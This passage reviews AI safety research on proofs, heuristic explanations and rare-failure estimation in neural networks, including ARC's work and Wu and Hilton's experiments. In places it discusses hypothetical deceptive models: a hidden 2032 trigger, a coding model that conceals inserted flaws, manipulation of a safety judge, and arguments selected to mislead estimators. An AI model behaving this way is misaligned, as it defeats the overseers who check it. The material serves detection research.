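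The choice of constant value is somewhat arbitrary, and a circuit might match the network only because of it. Hadad and colleagues therefore define a second guarantee, patching robustness. The circuit runs on the test image, while the parts outside it take the activations they would have if the full network ran on a second image from the region. The circuit passes if, for every possible second image, its output stays within $\delta$ of the network's output on the test image.

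Circuits from ordinary searches often failed both tests. The table shows the percentage that stayed within the tolerance over the whole region:

| Dataset | Sampled search, nearby inputs | Zero ablation, nearby replacement values | Average ablation, nearby replacement values |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 46.4% | 33.3% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 58.0% | 55.7% |
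| GTSRB (road signs) | 27.6% | 38.0% | 40.5% |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 57.1% | 63.3% |

The certified circuits scored 100% in every case because the search removes a component only if the verifier certifies what is left. They weren't always larger than the others. On MNIST, the circuits certified for patching averaged 17 neurons, compared with 20 for those from zero ablation. But certifying a CIFAR-10 circuit for patching took about 90 minutes on average.

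Guarantees can also make it easier to find a small circuit. With an ordinary score, adding a component to a good circuit can make it worse, so a search that removes one component at a time may stop too early. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the regions and activations, a circuit that has both guarantees keeps them when components are added. The same search then ends with a circuit that would lose the guarantees if any group of components were removed. A smaller circuit made of different components might still exist.

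These results are far from applying to large language models. The networks are small image classifiers of the kind used in verification competitions, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers struggle with state-of-the-art models. Gross and colleagues guarantee only an average over all possible inputs. The guarantees from Hadad and colleagues hold for each input individually, but only within small regions. Ruling out a hidden trigger would require a proof that covers each input individually across a broad domain.

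### Is proof too strict for large networks?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded the work of Gross and colleagues but doubts that proofs will ever work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that the notion of proof is "too strict". A proof has to account for every way the parts of a network might interact, even interactions that have nothing to do with the behaviour in question. Each possible interaction adds an error term that needs a worst-case bound, which loosens the overall guarantee.

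More generally, it is hard to prove that something has no structure. Mathematicians expect each digit to make up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, because they know of no pattern favouring any digit, but nobody has proved it. ARC gives a similar example from an image network, where one curve-detecting neuron feeds into a later one. To prove how the later neuron behaves, researchers would have to show that no other neuron cancels out the first. In practice they assume no such neuron exists unless someone finds one.

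ARC would make this kind of assumption openly. For the same Max-of-K networks, it produced a heuristic estimate that approximates the errors instead of bounding them. The estimate comes much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs do, but it could be wrong if someone has overlooked some structure.

Gross accepts much of this. He told Filan that he doesn't expect compact proofs about large models in the form companies deploy. At best, someone could run the model on the inputs and merge a few nearly identical cases, such as two capitalisations of the same word.

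But Gross sees no fundamental obstacle if developers are willing to change the model, which they might be when the stakes are very high. They could train it further to suppress noise that does nothing useful. Some noise is harder to remove because it comes from circuits that do important work elsewhere. For this noise, Gross suggests replacing random arrangements with systematic ones. For example, random vectors in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so features stored along them interfere very little. To prove this for a particular set of vectors, researchers would normally have to check every pair. If they had chosen the vectors by a rule, they could use the rule to bound the interference.

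This is a reasonable answer to ARC's objection, because developers don't need to prove a lack of structure if they build in structure that serves the same purpose. But it is untested on large models, and nobody knows how much capability developers would have to give up. Better automated theorem provers would help to find proofs, but not where no short proof exists.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Gross and colleagues themselves suggest relaxing worst-case bounds to heuristic ones. Gross imagines combining proofs for the structured parts of a network with sampling or default assumptions for the rest. The result would be weaker than a proof, because a deceptive mechanism could be hidden in the part assumed to be noise.

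### Whether the property is the right one

Even a perfect proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. In Max-of-K, that property is easy to write down because everyone agrees what the largest number is. Nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer from a language model, let alone of deception. Certified circuits have a similar limitation, because the certificate shows that the circuit matches the network, including any misbehavior.

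Gross and colleagues also reason about exact real numbers in their proof, but the program that runs uses rounded ones. They expect existing methods to be able to bound the difference but leave this to future work.

Gross proposed starting with a weak substitute for safety. Researchers might try to prove that, for any text up to a certain length, a second model would judge the first model's reply to be safe. Filan objected that a reply can look good without being good, and that a model trying to deceive its overseers would make sure its replies look good. Gross answered that a compact proof would also show why the replies look good, so people could see whether the main reason is that they are good or that the model manipulates the judge.

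This would be valuable, but some of the assurance would then come from people reading the proof rather than from the theorem itself. The proof would also have to be short enough to read, and Gross expects that for models of this size only if developers change the models first.

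## The case for heuristic explanations in place of proofs

ARC's alternative to proof is what it calls a heuristic explanation, or heuristic argument. Its researchers would assume that a network has no structure beyond what someone has pointed out, calculate an estimate on that basis, and revise the estimate when someone points out more structure. Like a proof, a heuristic explanation gives reasons for its conclusion, but a later discovery can overturn it.

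### How mathematicians estimate what they can't prove

Mathematicians reason this way when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be 0. Christiano and colleagues work through a richer example, the number of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Roughly 1 in $\ln N$ of the whole numbers up to $N$ is prime, where $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. Calculating how often $x$ and $x+2$ are both prime is extremely hard. Under the presumption of independence, if we know how likely two events are but nothing about how they are related, we multiply their probabilities by default.

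$$\mathbb{P}(x\text{ and }x+2\text{ are both prime})\approx\frac{1}{\ln N}\times\frac{1}{\ln N}$$

For $N$ = 1 million this is about 1 in 191, which gives an estimate of 5,200 pairs. We can improve the estimate by noticing connections. If $x$ is a prime above 2, then $x+2$ is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Similar facts about divisibility by 3, 5 and so on lower that chance. Together these adjustments raise the estimate by about 30%, to 6,900. Small numbers are also prime more often than numbers near a million, and allowing for that gives about 8,250, compared with a true count of 8,169.

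The same reasoning predicts that there are infinitely many twin primes, because the expected number keeps growing with $N$. The proven results are much weaker. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, as the Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录！* (2026). The record had stood at 246 for about 12 years until that week.

The presumption of independence can also fail completely. It gives the same first estimate for pairs of primes that differ by 1, and again predicts infinitely many with probability 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues stress that these probabilities cover only chance in how the primes fall, not the possibility that someone has overlooked a connection.

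The overlooked connection can be much harder to see. For the equation $a^3+b^3=c^3$, the heuristic estimate is infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers, with about three among values of $a$ and $b$ up to a million. A search of that range finds none, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. The equation actually has no solutions. The estimate is wrong because a formula turns any solution into a larger one, and careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one through this formula. Since there are no small solutions, there can't be any large ones, and the estimated probability that a solution exists falls from 1 to 0.

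That kind of reversal seems unusual. Euler conjectured in 1769 that $a^4+b^4+c^4=d^4$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers, while the heuristic method predicts infinitely many solutions that are very sparse. In 1988 a mathematician proved Euler wrong. The smallest solution has $d$ = 422,481.

Christiano and colleagues also sampled from a list of 105 Wikipedia pages on unsolved problems in number theory. They estimate that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than three quarters of the conjectures, though they warn against taking the figure too seriously. The figure measures how widely the method applies, not how often its answers are right.

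### Heuristic estimators

Mathematicians judge these arguments informally. ARC wants an algorithm that can do it, because nobody could check by eye an argument about billions of weights. The model is a proof verifier, a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof and checks whether the proof is valid. A heuristic estimator would take a quantity $X$ and a set of arguments $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$, and return a best guess:

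$$\tilde{\mathbb{E}}(X,\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)$$

A verifier gives no result for a statement until someone supplies a valid proof or disproof, whereas an estimator always returns a number, even with no arguments. The estimator also has to combine several arguments, since some may give reasons to expect a high value and others a low one.

For example, take the square roots of the 20 whole numbers from 101 to 120 and add up the sixth digit after each decimal point. Before calculating any roots, we have no reason to favour any digit, so we expect each to be 4.5 on average and the total to be $20\times4.5=90$. An argument here could be the calculation of one root. The sixth digit for 101 is 5, so the estimate becomes $5+19\times4.5=90.5$. The digit for 102 is 4, which brings it back to 90. With all 20 calculations, the estimator would return the exact total, 78.

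The first calculation moved the estimate from 90 to 90.5, away from the truth, although it was correct. Christiano and colleagues don't expect any estimator to avoid this. They do expect a good one to meet six conditions:

- The estimate for a constant is that constant.
- The estimate for $X+Y$ is the sum of the estimates for $X$ and $Y$, and doubling a quantity doubles its estimate.
- If someone can prove that $X$ is at least 0, there is a matching argument that keeps the estimate at or above 0, whatever other arguments come with it.
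- Adding an irrelevant argument changes nothing.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
- If no argument gives a reason to think that $X$ and $Y$ are related, the estimate for $XY$ is the product of the two estimates.

The fourth and sixth conditions are informal because nobody has defined exactly when an argument is irrelevant or when it relates two quantities. In 2022 the team knew of no estimator that met all six.

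### Why simple versions fail

One simple estimator takes the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are each either 0 or 1, but have such complicated definitions that we can't prove anything else about them. The midpoint estimate is then 1/2 for each of the products $AB$, $A(1-B)$, $(1-A)B$ and $(1-A)(1-B)$. Exactly one of these four products must equal 1, so the estimates should add up to 1, but they add up to 2. The presumption of independence would give an estimate of 1/4 for each product.

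Another approach is to assume independence everywhere. Christiano and colleagues try this on a Boolean circuit, which combines true-or-false inputs through gates such as AND and OR. In their example the final gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. Each of those inputs comes from an AND gate, which the method estimates to be 1 with probability 3/8. If the two were independent, they would differ with probability

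$$\tfrac38\times\tfrac58+\tfrac58\times\tfrac38=\tfrac{30}{64}\approx47\%$$

The true figure is 2 in 8, or 25%. The two AND gates share an input, so they agree more often than the method assumes.

An estimator therefore has to track some of the connections. Tracking all of them would take too long in a large network, so the team let the arguments list the ones that matter and set the rest to zero. This can produce impossible answers. Suppose $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ each have mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, is 0.9 for $X$ and $Y$ and also for $Y$ and $Z$. Nobody has calculated it for $X$ and $Z$, so the estimator sets it to 0. Then

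$$\tilde{\mathbb{E}}\big[(X-2Y+Z)^2\big]=6-4(0.9)-4(0.9)+2(0)=-1.2$$

A square can't have a negative average, but this estimate can be repaired. If $X$ closely follows $Y$, and $Y$ closely follows $Z$, we should expect $X$ to follow $Z$ to some extent. Replacing the 0 used for the missing connection between $X$ and $Z$ with $0.9\times0.9=0.81$ raises the estimate to 0.42. The same problem arises with connections among larger groups of variables, and there the team knew of no repair that avoided slowing the calculation exponentially. Rounding negative estimates up to 0 would lose information and break the rule about sums. The general version of this method, cumulant propagation, meets all the conditions except respect for proofs.

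The main open problem is to find an estimator that accepts sound arguments and can't be led astray by spurious ones. To test a candidate, researchers would take an argument that mathematicians find compelling, such as the one about twin primes, which leads to some answer $\mu$. The estimator passes if someone can write the argument in formal terms as $\pi$, so that

$$\tilde{\mathbb{E}}(X,\pi,\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)\approx\mu$$

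whatever other arguments an adversary adds. A genuine reason to revise the twin prime estimate substantially would be a major discovery, so an argument that moves it very far is probably spurious. The team planned to keep a private set of test cases, since anyone could pass a public one by building the answers into the estimator.

### Measuring understanding in bits

ARC also wants to measure how much an explanation explains. Its method, surprise accounting, uses the standard measure of surprise from information theory: an event with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. A coin that lands heads carries 1 bit, and ten heads in a row carry 10. The total surprise has two parts:

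$$\text{total surprise}=\text{surprise of the explanation}+\text{surprise given the explanation}$$

The first part counts the things in the explanation that happen to work out for no apparent reason. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still looks to someone who accepts the explanation. They correspond roughly to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound. Unlike those two, they share a unit, so we can add them.

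ARC's example is a Boolean circuit in which a top half and a bottom half each process the same eight inputs, and a final gate combines the results. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. The table shows how the total falls as someone notices more of the circuit's structure.

| What someone has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise left over | Total (bits) |
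|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin landing heads, so 256 of them carry 256 bits. A brute-force proof would also have to check 256 cases.

An OR gate outputs TRUE unless both its inputs are FALSE, so on random inputs it outputs TRUE three quarters of the time. Each TRUE output then carries only $\log_2(1/0.75)$, or about 0.415 bits. Noticing that the gate is an OR takes 1 bit, because it could equally have been an AND.

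Next, we consider the NOT gates, which reverse a signal. We can pair each connection in the top half with its counterpart in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one connection in every pair has a NOT gate. In the later layers, either both have one or neither does. These are 15 facts that could each have gone either way, so including them adds 15 bits to the explanation. The paired signals start as exact opposites, but the correlation halves with every layer if we still treat the AND and OR gates as random. The two inputs to the final gate therefore have a correlation of −0.125. This makes them slightly less likely to both be FALSE, which raises the chance that the final gate outputs TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125. The higher chance reduces the bits needed to account for the output by about 15.08, slightly more than the 15 bits added.

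The last pattern is that wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Stating these seven facts takes 7 bits. Combined with the earlier patterns, they imply by De Morgan's laws, which relate AND, OR and NOT, that the bottom half always gives the opposite answer to the top half. The final gate therefore computes "P or not P", which is always true.

At this point the explanation is also a proof, because every step follows logically and no default assumptions remain. This circuit is special in that respect. A cryptographic hash function, for example, scrambles its input so thoroughly that the best explanation may be to treat the output as random, which will never amount to a proof.

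Surprise accounting can also help researchers decide when to stop looking for a better explanation. ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and then making 23 two-way choices that guaranteed the output would be TRUE. The best explanation found so far also comes to 23 bits, so there is no reason to expect a better one. For a trained network, researchers would have to work out how much selection the training process had applied, which is much harder.

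The method offers a sensible way to answer an old question in interpretability, whether a lookup table counts as an explanation of how a network recalls facts. The table is good enough if no other explanation has a lower total. If the network uses some general rule, an explanation that includes the rule may have a lower total than the table.

But the totals depend on a reference class, which is the set of circuits this one is assumed to come from. The example assumes that each gate was equally likely to be an AND or an OR. With four equally likely types, each of the eight facts about gate types would have taken 2 bits instead of 1, and the final total would have been 31. The second and third explanations are only 0.08 bits apart, so a different assumption about how common NOT gates are could reverse their order. ARC's researchers accept that the choice is somewhat arbitrary and would like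 to allow explanations that use or combine different reference classes, but they haven't found a principled way to do it. The drop from 256 bits to 23 would still be large under most reasonable choices, but a comparison between two partial explanations of a real network might change with the reference class.

### The estimate for Max-of-K

Gabriel Wu, a visitor at ARC, wrote the heuristic explanation of the Max-of-K model, roughly following the cubic proof of Gross and colleagues. ARC reports that Wu's estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds, as we should expect if most of the errors are unrelated and cancel out.

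With Max-of-K, researchers can check the estimate by running the model on every input. For a language model, they would have no such check on the estimate for a very rare failure, where they would need it most.

### Arguments chosen to mislead

The value of a heuristic argument, unlike that of a valid proof, depends on who supplies it, because a dishonest person can choose which true facts to mention. In the square root example, nine of the 20 digits are 5 or more, and those nine add up to 60. If someone shows the estimator only those nine calculations, it will return $60+11\times4.5=109.5$. Every calculation is correct, but the estimate is much further from the true total of 78 than the original guess of 90 was.

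Christiano and colleagues show that an opponent can't always fix this by presenting arguments on the other side. In one example, a third of the numbers in a long list are 2 and the rest are −1, so the average is 0. One debater reveals a 2 on each turn and the other reveals a −1. After ten turns each, the estimate for the total has risen to 10, only because the 2s are further from the average than the −1s. Proved upper and lower limits don't always help either. Christiano and colleagues also construct a quantity that must lie between −1 and 1, and show that well-chosen arguments could push its estimate back and forth between those limits forever.

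They reply that an estimate can still be a reasonable belief if nobody has selected the arguments to mislead. If someone may have, a careful reasoner would also have to consider how the arguments were chosen, which a heuristic estimator doesn't do. The failures also seem limited to badly behaved quantities, such as infinite sums whose value depends on a delicate balance of positive and negative terms. They write that the problem would call the whole project into question if it also affected ordinary quantities.

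This matters for safety because the explanation may come from a developer who wants to release the model or from an AI system that nobody fully trusts. ARC's more recent plan is to take the choice of arguments away from both by having an algorithm build the explanation as the network trains. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) argues that the estimator then doesn't need to verify the explanation. If researchers can show that the algorithm and the estimator together give accurate estimates on average over the randomness in training, that guarantee covers any mistakes in the explanation. This is a good answer to deliberate selection, although a guarantee on average gives little assurance about one unlucky training run.

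### Searching instead of proving

Anyone who relies on a heuristic explanation must be able to claim that researchers have searched hard enough for hidden structure. ARC hopes to reach a robust conclusion by "having searched thoroughly enough for structure", rather than by establishing worst-case bounds over every structure that could exist. The resulting estimate doesn't include the chance that the search missed something.

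Suppose a coding model does serious harm only if it inserts a security flaw and also hides the flaw from reviewers, and each happens in 1 of 10,000 uses. If the two are independent, both happen in 1 of 100 million uses, or about ten times a day for a model with a billion daily uses. If a single hidden mechanism causes both, which is the case a safety team worries about, they could happen together 100,000 times a day, or 10,000 times as often as estimated under the default assumption of independence.

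An example from Christiano and colleagues shows that the risk is greatest for small probabilities. Fifteen balls start on the left half of a frictionless pool table, moving in random directions, and the question is whether most of them will be on the left later. If we treat the balls as independent, each soon has almost exactly a 50% chance of being on either side, and the small remaining bias towards the left shrinks exponentially with time. This answers the original question very well. But if all the balls start out far enough apart and moving almost parallel to the centre line, they can go $t$ seconds without colliding or crossing it. The chance of this shrinks only like $1/t^{15}$, so for long times it accounts for most of the bias, and the independence assumption leaves it out.

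ARC answers that failures of this kind have reasons, which someone can find and add to the argument. The parallel paths are easy to understand once someone mentions them. Similarly, Chebyshev noticed in 1853 that primes more often leave a remainder of 3 than of 1 when divided by 4, although a simple heuristic would predict a tie. Mathematicians later found a heuristic argument for the difference. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by an ARC researcher, makes the general claim that when a heuristic argument fails, there is a more sophisticated one that would explain the failure.

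Even if that is true, researchers may find the better argument too late. Mathematicians took decades to explain Chebyshev's observation, and they knew there was something to explain, whereas researchers have no such clue about a trigger that has never fired. The same account accepts that analysing a finished network could be hopeless if someone had deliberately scrambled its weights with strong cryptographic methods. This is another reason ARC wants to watch training.

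A critic could also say that ARC gave up on proofs too early, since AI systems now prove results that seemed out of reach a few years ago. The Riemann hypothesis is a good test of this criticism. Give each whole number a score of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, counting repeats. If the scores behaved like coin tosses, the size of their total up to $N$ would usually be around $\sqrt N$. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a slightly looser version of this prediction. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved it in November 2026, in about 17 million lines of code.

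The heuristic was right, and a proof eventually followed. But ARC's main objection is that many true statements may have no proof of a usable length. For example, a rule might produce an endless string of 0s and 1s with no pattern. After the first hundred digits, the share of 1s in the string so far will almost certainly stay above 1%. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a statement can be true and have no proof, because a proof would have to rely on some pattern. The progress of 2026 is therefore likely to help most with the structured parts of a network, which strengthens the case for Gross's idea of using proofs for those parts and default assumptions for the rest.

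### The formal problem in 2026

No one has yet found the estimator that Christiano and colleagues asked for. Linearity and respect for proofs still look like sound requirements, but some estimators meet both and behave unreasonably. ARC therefore explored a further condition, that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors, because if we could tell in advance that new information would raise our estimate, we should have raised it already.

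The idea is appealing, but it proved hard to state in a useful form. One version required the errors to average out over a whole class of problems. Even for a simple class, finding the right weights for the obvious way of combining two easy estimates was as hard as solving problems with no known fast algorithm. In another case, this version led to an estimator that could return a negative number for a sum of nonnegative terms.

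Since 2025 ARC has aimed to match the accuracy of random sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC says it previously had no particular benchmark for deciding whether a method was good enough. An explanation could have met the new target simply by containing the answer, so ARC requires the estimator to answer randomly chosen questions about the same network, which makes a single stored answer useless.

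The researchers have had success with networks whose weights are random. Trained networks are harder, because training creates structure that researchers have to find. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) lists both trained networks and networks chosen by an adversary as open problems, and says that solving them will probably require access to the process that produced the weights. According to the personal account from ARC, the team still has no clear definition of the "mechanistic" estimates it is looking for, and doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and using it to correct an estimate. The account also says that continued failure to find good toy examples "will be a huge red flag".

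## Estimating the probability of failures too rare to sample

ARC plans to use heuristic explanations to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, even if it has never done so in a test. The estimator would combine the explanation built up during training with the model's weights and a description of the inputs. Developers would then train the model to lower this estimate, much as they train it to lower its loss.

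ARC sets this up as a contest over how often the catastrophe detector $C$ flags the model's output:

$$\min_M\ \max_D\ \mathbb{P}_{x\sim D}[C(M(x))=1]$$

An opponent looks for a distribution of inputs $D$ on which catastrophes are likely, and the developers adjust the model $M$ to make them unlikely. As in Christiano's proposal to let an adversary describe a bad input, the opponent only has to find a distribution that contains failures, not an actual failure.

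*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) sets out the formal problem. The researcher has $D$, $M$ and $C$ but can run the model only $n$ times, and the probability to be estimated is far below $1/n$. Plain sampling then nearly always gives an estimate of 0, whether the true probability is 1 in 10 billion or billions of times smaller.

Knowing something about the internal structure can make a rare failure's probability much easier to estimate. In an example from ARC, the detector fires only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the researcher knows from the internals that the conditions are independent, the probability that all three hold is $10^{-18}$. Estimating each condition's probability separately takes about 3 million samples in total, while observing all three together would take about $10^{18}$.

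### Testing the idea on small language models

Wu and Hilton used three transformers, with one, two and four layers. The rare event was the model predicting one particular token as the most likely next token. They fed the models eight kinds of random text, including hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code, Spanish words, and capital letters following "He screamed:".

To find the true probabilities, they ran the models on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) inputs of each kind. For each model and kind of text, they picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimation method could make only $2^{16}$ (65,536) model calls. With that many samples, a target at the top of the range would appear 0.66 times on average, and one at the bottom 0.00007 times.

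Two of the methods use importance sampling. The researcher draws inputs from a different distribution $Q$, under which the target is more common, and corrects for the change by weighting each result:

$$\mathbb{P}_{x\sim D}[M(x)=t]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\frac{D(x)}{Q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right]$$

The last factor is 1 if the model outputs the target $t$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose the target appears only after a word that occurs in 1 in 10 million inputs. The researcher inserts the word into half the samples, so each sample with the word gets a weight of $10^{-7}/0.5=2\times10^{-7}$. If 400 of 1,000 samples produce the target, the estimate is $400\times2\times10^{-7}/1{,}000=8\times10^{-8}$.

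The methods differ in how they choose $Q$. The first treats each position separately and raises the frequency of each token according to how much it increases the target's score on average. The second takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that raise the score, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination, such as two identical tokens at the end.

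### Turning $n$ samples into $n^2$

Wu and Hilton's alternative, quadratic logit decomposition, works from $n$ ordinary inputs instead of searching for inputs that produce the target. It takes the activations from each input just before the model converts them into scores for each token, and splits them into $a$, the component along a direction that favours the target, and $b$, the rest. If the two parts are independent, any $a$ could have occurred with any $b$. The researcher can therefore combine every $a$ with every $b$ and count how many of the $n^2$ combinations would produce the target. Sorting the values first makes the count almost as fast as checking $n$ samples.

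For example, suppose the target needs an unusual $a$ and an unusual $b$, and each occurs in 1 of 10,000 inputs. If the two are independent, a run of 65,536 samples will contain about 6.6 of each, but almost certainly no input with both. Pairing every sampled $a$ with every sampled $b$ gives about 43 successes among 4.3 billion combinations, which matches the true rate of 1 in 100 million. But if a tenth of inputs with the unusual $a$ also have the unusual $b$, the true rate is 1 in 100,000 and the estimate is a thousand times too low.

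Both importance sampling methods beat this method, which in turn beat a simpler one that fits a bell curve to the target's score relative to competing outputs. The simpler method did barely better than guessing the same number for every target. The importance sampler that treats positions separately did best on the smaller models, and the random walk did best on the larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models.

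Wu and Hilton still prefer estimates based on activations, even though importance sampling performed better. Importance sampling can work only if the search finds inputs that produce the target, so it fails in the cases where red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave, also fails. If a model outputs the cryptographic hash of its input, for instance, no feasible search will find an input with a particular hash, but we can still estimate that hash's probability by treating the output as random. Their preference also depends on how developers would use the estimate in training. Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate means training on the bad inputs the search found, which is ordinary adversarial training, whereas lowering an estimate based on activations could remove a failure that no search had found.

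The talk *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it judges that the year is 2032. Testers could show it fake newspapers from 2032, but it might notice that the details don't fit. They could instead randomise the details, such as the president's name, so that some of the newspapers would be convincing. If three neurons each check one detail and harm follows when all three fire, an estimator could analyse the network to estimate the probability of harm without anyone finding a convincing newspaper.

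This is a good reason to keep working on the approach, but not evidence that it works. Quadratic logit decomposition uses only the last layer of activations, and Hilton hopes that future methods will make much more use of earlier layers. David Matolcsi, who spent a year at ARC, likes the experiments but points out in the post *Low Probability Estimation* that they ultimately produced a negative result for ARC's methods.

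### When uncorrelated parts are not independent

Quadratic logit decomposition chooses $a$ and $b$ to be uncorrelated, meaning that there is no linear trend between them, but they can still depend on each other. Suppose $X$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and $Y=X^2$. Their correlation is 0, although $X$ determines $Y$ completely. Pairing their values as if they were independent would give a probability of 1/9 that $X$ is 1 and $Y$ is 0, which is impossible.

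Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the method usually overestimates rare probabilities, especially the smallest. They attribute this to language model activations having far more extreme values than a bell curve would predict.

Their own method, a form of adaptive multilevel splitting, breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. The score $s$ is the margin by which the target token beats its best rival, which is negative on nearly all inputs. The method starts with many sets of activations and keeps those above a threshold. It copies the survivors, changes each copy slightly without letting it fall below the threshold, and then raises the threshold. This continues until the threshold reaches 0, where the model would output the target. The estimate is the product of the shares that survived:

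$$\mathbb{P}(s\ge0)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{P}(s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1})$$

If half survive each time, 27 rounds reach a probability of about 7 in a billion.

To judge which changes are plausible, the method needs a model of how activations are usually distributed. Parulekar and Liu fit a distribution with heavier tails than a bell curve to ordinary samples. By default, it still treats the coordinates as independent, and they acknowledge that they make this assumption explicit and adjustable but don't remove it. The method may also find activations that no real text could produce.

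### How the penalty changes the ranking

Whether the new method is better depends on the cost of different errors. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $\hat p$ of a true probability $p$ by

$$\frac{p}{\hat p}-\ln\frac{p}{\hat p}-1$$

This depends only on the ratio, so an error by a factor of ten matters as much at $10^{-9}$ as at $10^{-5}$. It becomes infinite when the estimate is 0, which happens often with importance sampling. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates using a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have the true probabilities in practice. They propose a family of penalties that stay finite at 0:

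$$p^{\alpha-2}\int_p^{\hat p}(t-p)(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant, and $\alpha$ sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. If we ignore $\varepsilon$, setting $\alpha$ to 2 gives Wu and Hilton's score.

| $\alpha$ | Cost of an estimate 10 times too high | Cost of an estimate 10 times too low | Splitting or quadratic decomposition? |
|---|---|---|---|
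| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 | Splitting with one and four layers, a tie with two |
| 2 | 1.40 | 6.70 | Quadratic decomposition |

When underestimates and overestimates were penalized equally, splitting also beat both importance sampling methods on the one-layer and four-layer models. Quadratic decomposition did better than splitting when underestimates were penalized more heavily, because its errors were mostly overestimates.

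A safety team may reasonably prefer overestimates, but a tendency to overestimate on these tokens doesn't guarantee an upper bound. The example with the unusual $a$ and $b$ shows that the same assumption can produce a serious underestimate on another network. The smallest "true" probabilities are also uncertain, because at $10^{-9}$, 4.3 billion samples contain only about four successes, which gives a standard error of about 48%. Both sets of experiments concern a single output token and random strings of unrelated input tokens, which are much simpler than the long responses and realistic prompts that worry safety teams.

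### The matching sampling principle

ARC's current aim of matching random sampling comes from a conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle. According to this conjecture, if researchers can estimate a quantity by random sampling, they can estimate it at least as well by reasoning from the network's structure.

More exactly, for every type of network there is an estimator $\mathbb{G}$, and for every choice of weights $\theta$ there is an explanation $\pi$ about as long as the weights or shorter. With the computing time of $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network, the estimator achieves

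$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big]$$

where $c$ is a randomly chosen question about the network and $x$ is the rest of the input. The right-hand side is the error that sampling would have. For example, with time for 10,000 runs, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and the average squared error can be at most a ten-thousandth of the variance.

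The estimator must also be mechanistic, meaning it never assumes that unseen cases resemble those it has checked. Suppose a crude argument gives 0 as a network's average output, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. A sampler would estimate an average of 1. If the network has $2^n$ possible inputs, a mechanistic estimator would return $100/2^n$, because there is no reason yet to think the other inputs behave the same way. Given an explanation of why the output is always 1, it would return 1.

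ARC argues for the principle on the grounds that any pattern a sampler can detect must have a cause. Suppose a circuit of logic gates outputs 1 on 49% of inputs when a simple calculation predicts 50%. The gates might share inputs, and the explanation can include this fact. Or the output might depend on only the first 10 bits of the input, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. The explanation then only has to identify the 10 bits, because the estimator can check the combinations itself.

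ARC aims only to match sampling across all networks, but hopes the same methods would do far better on trained networks, which contain more structure to exploit. The algorithm that builds the explanation during training may use about as much computation as the training itself, and ARC considers doubling the computation well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

### Cumulant propagation

ARC's most successful method so far, cumulant propagation, calculates the distribution of activations in each layer from that of the layer before. It describes each distribution by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure departures from a bell curve, such as a long tail on one side.

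A tiny network shows how this works. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are independent and follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean 0 and variance 1. The next layer calculates

$$z_1=0.6x_1+0.8x_2,\qquad z_2=x_1$$

The weighted sums $z_1$ and $z_2$ each have mean 0 and variance 1 (for $z_1$, $0.36+0.64$), and their covariance is 0.6.

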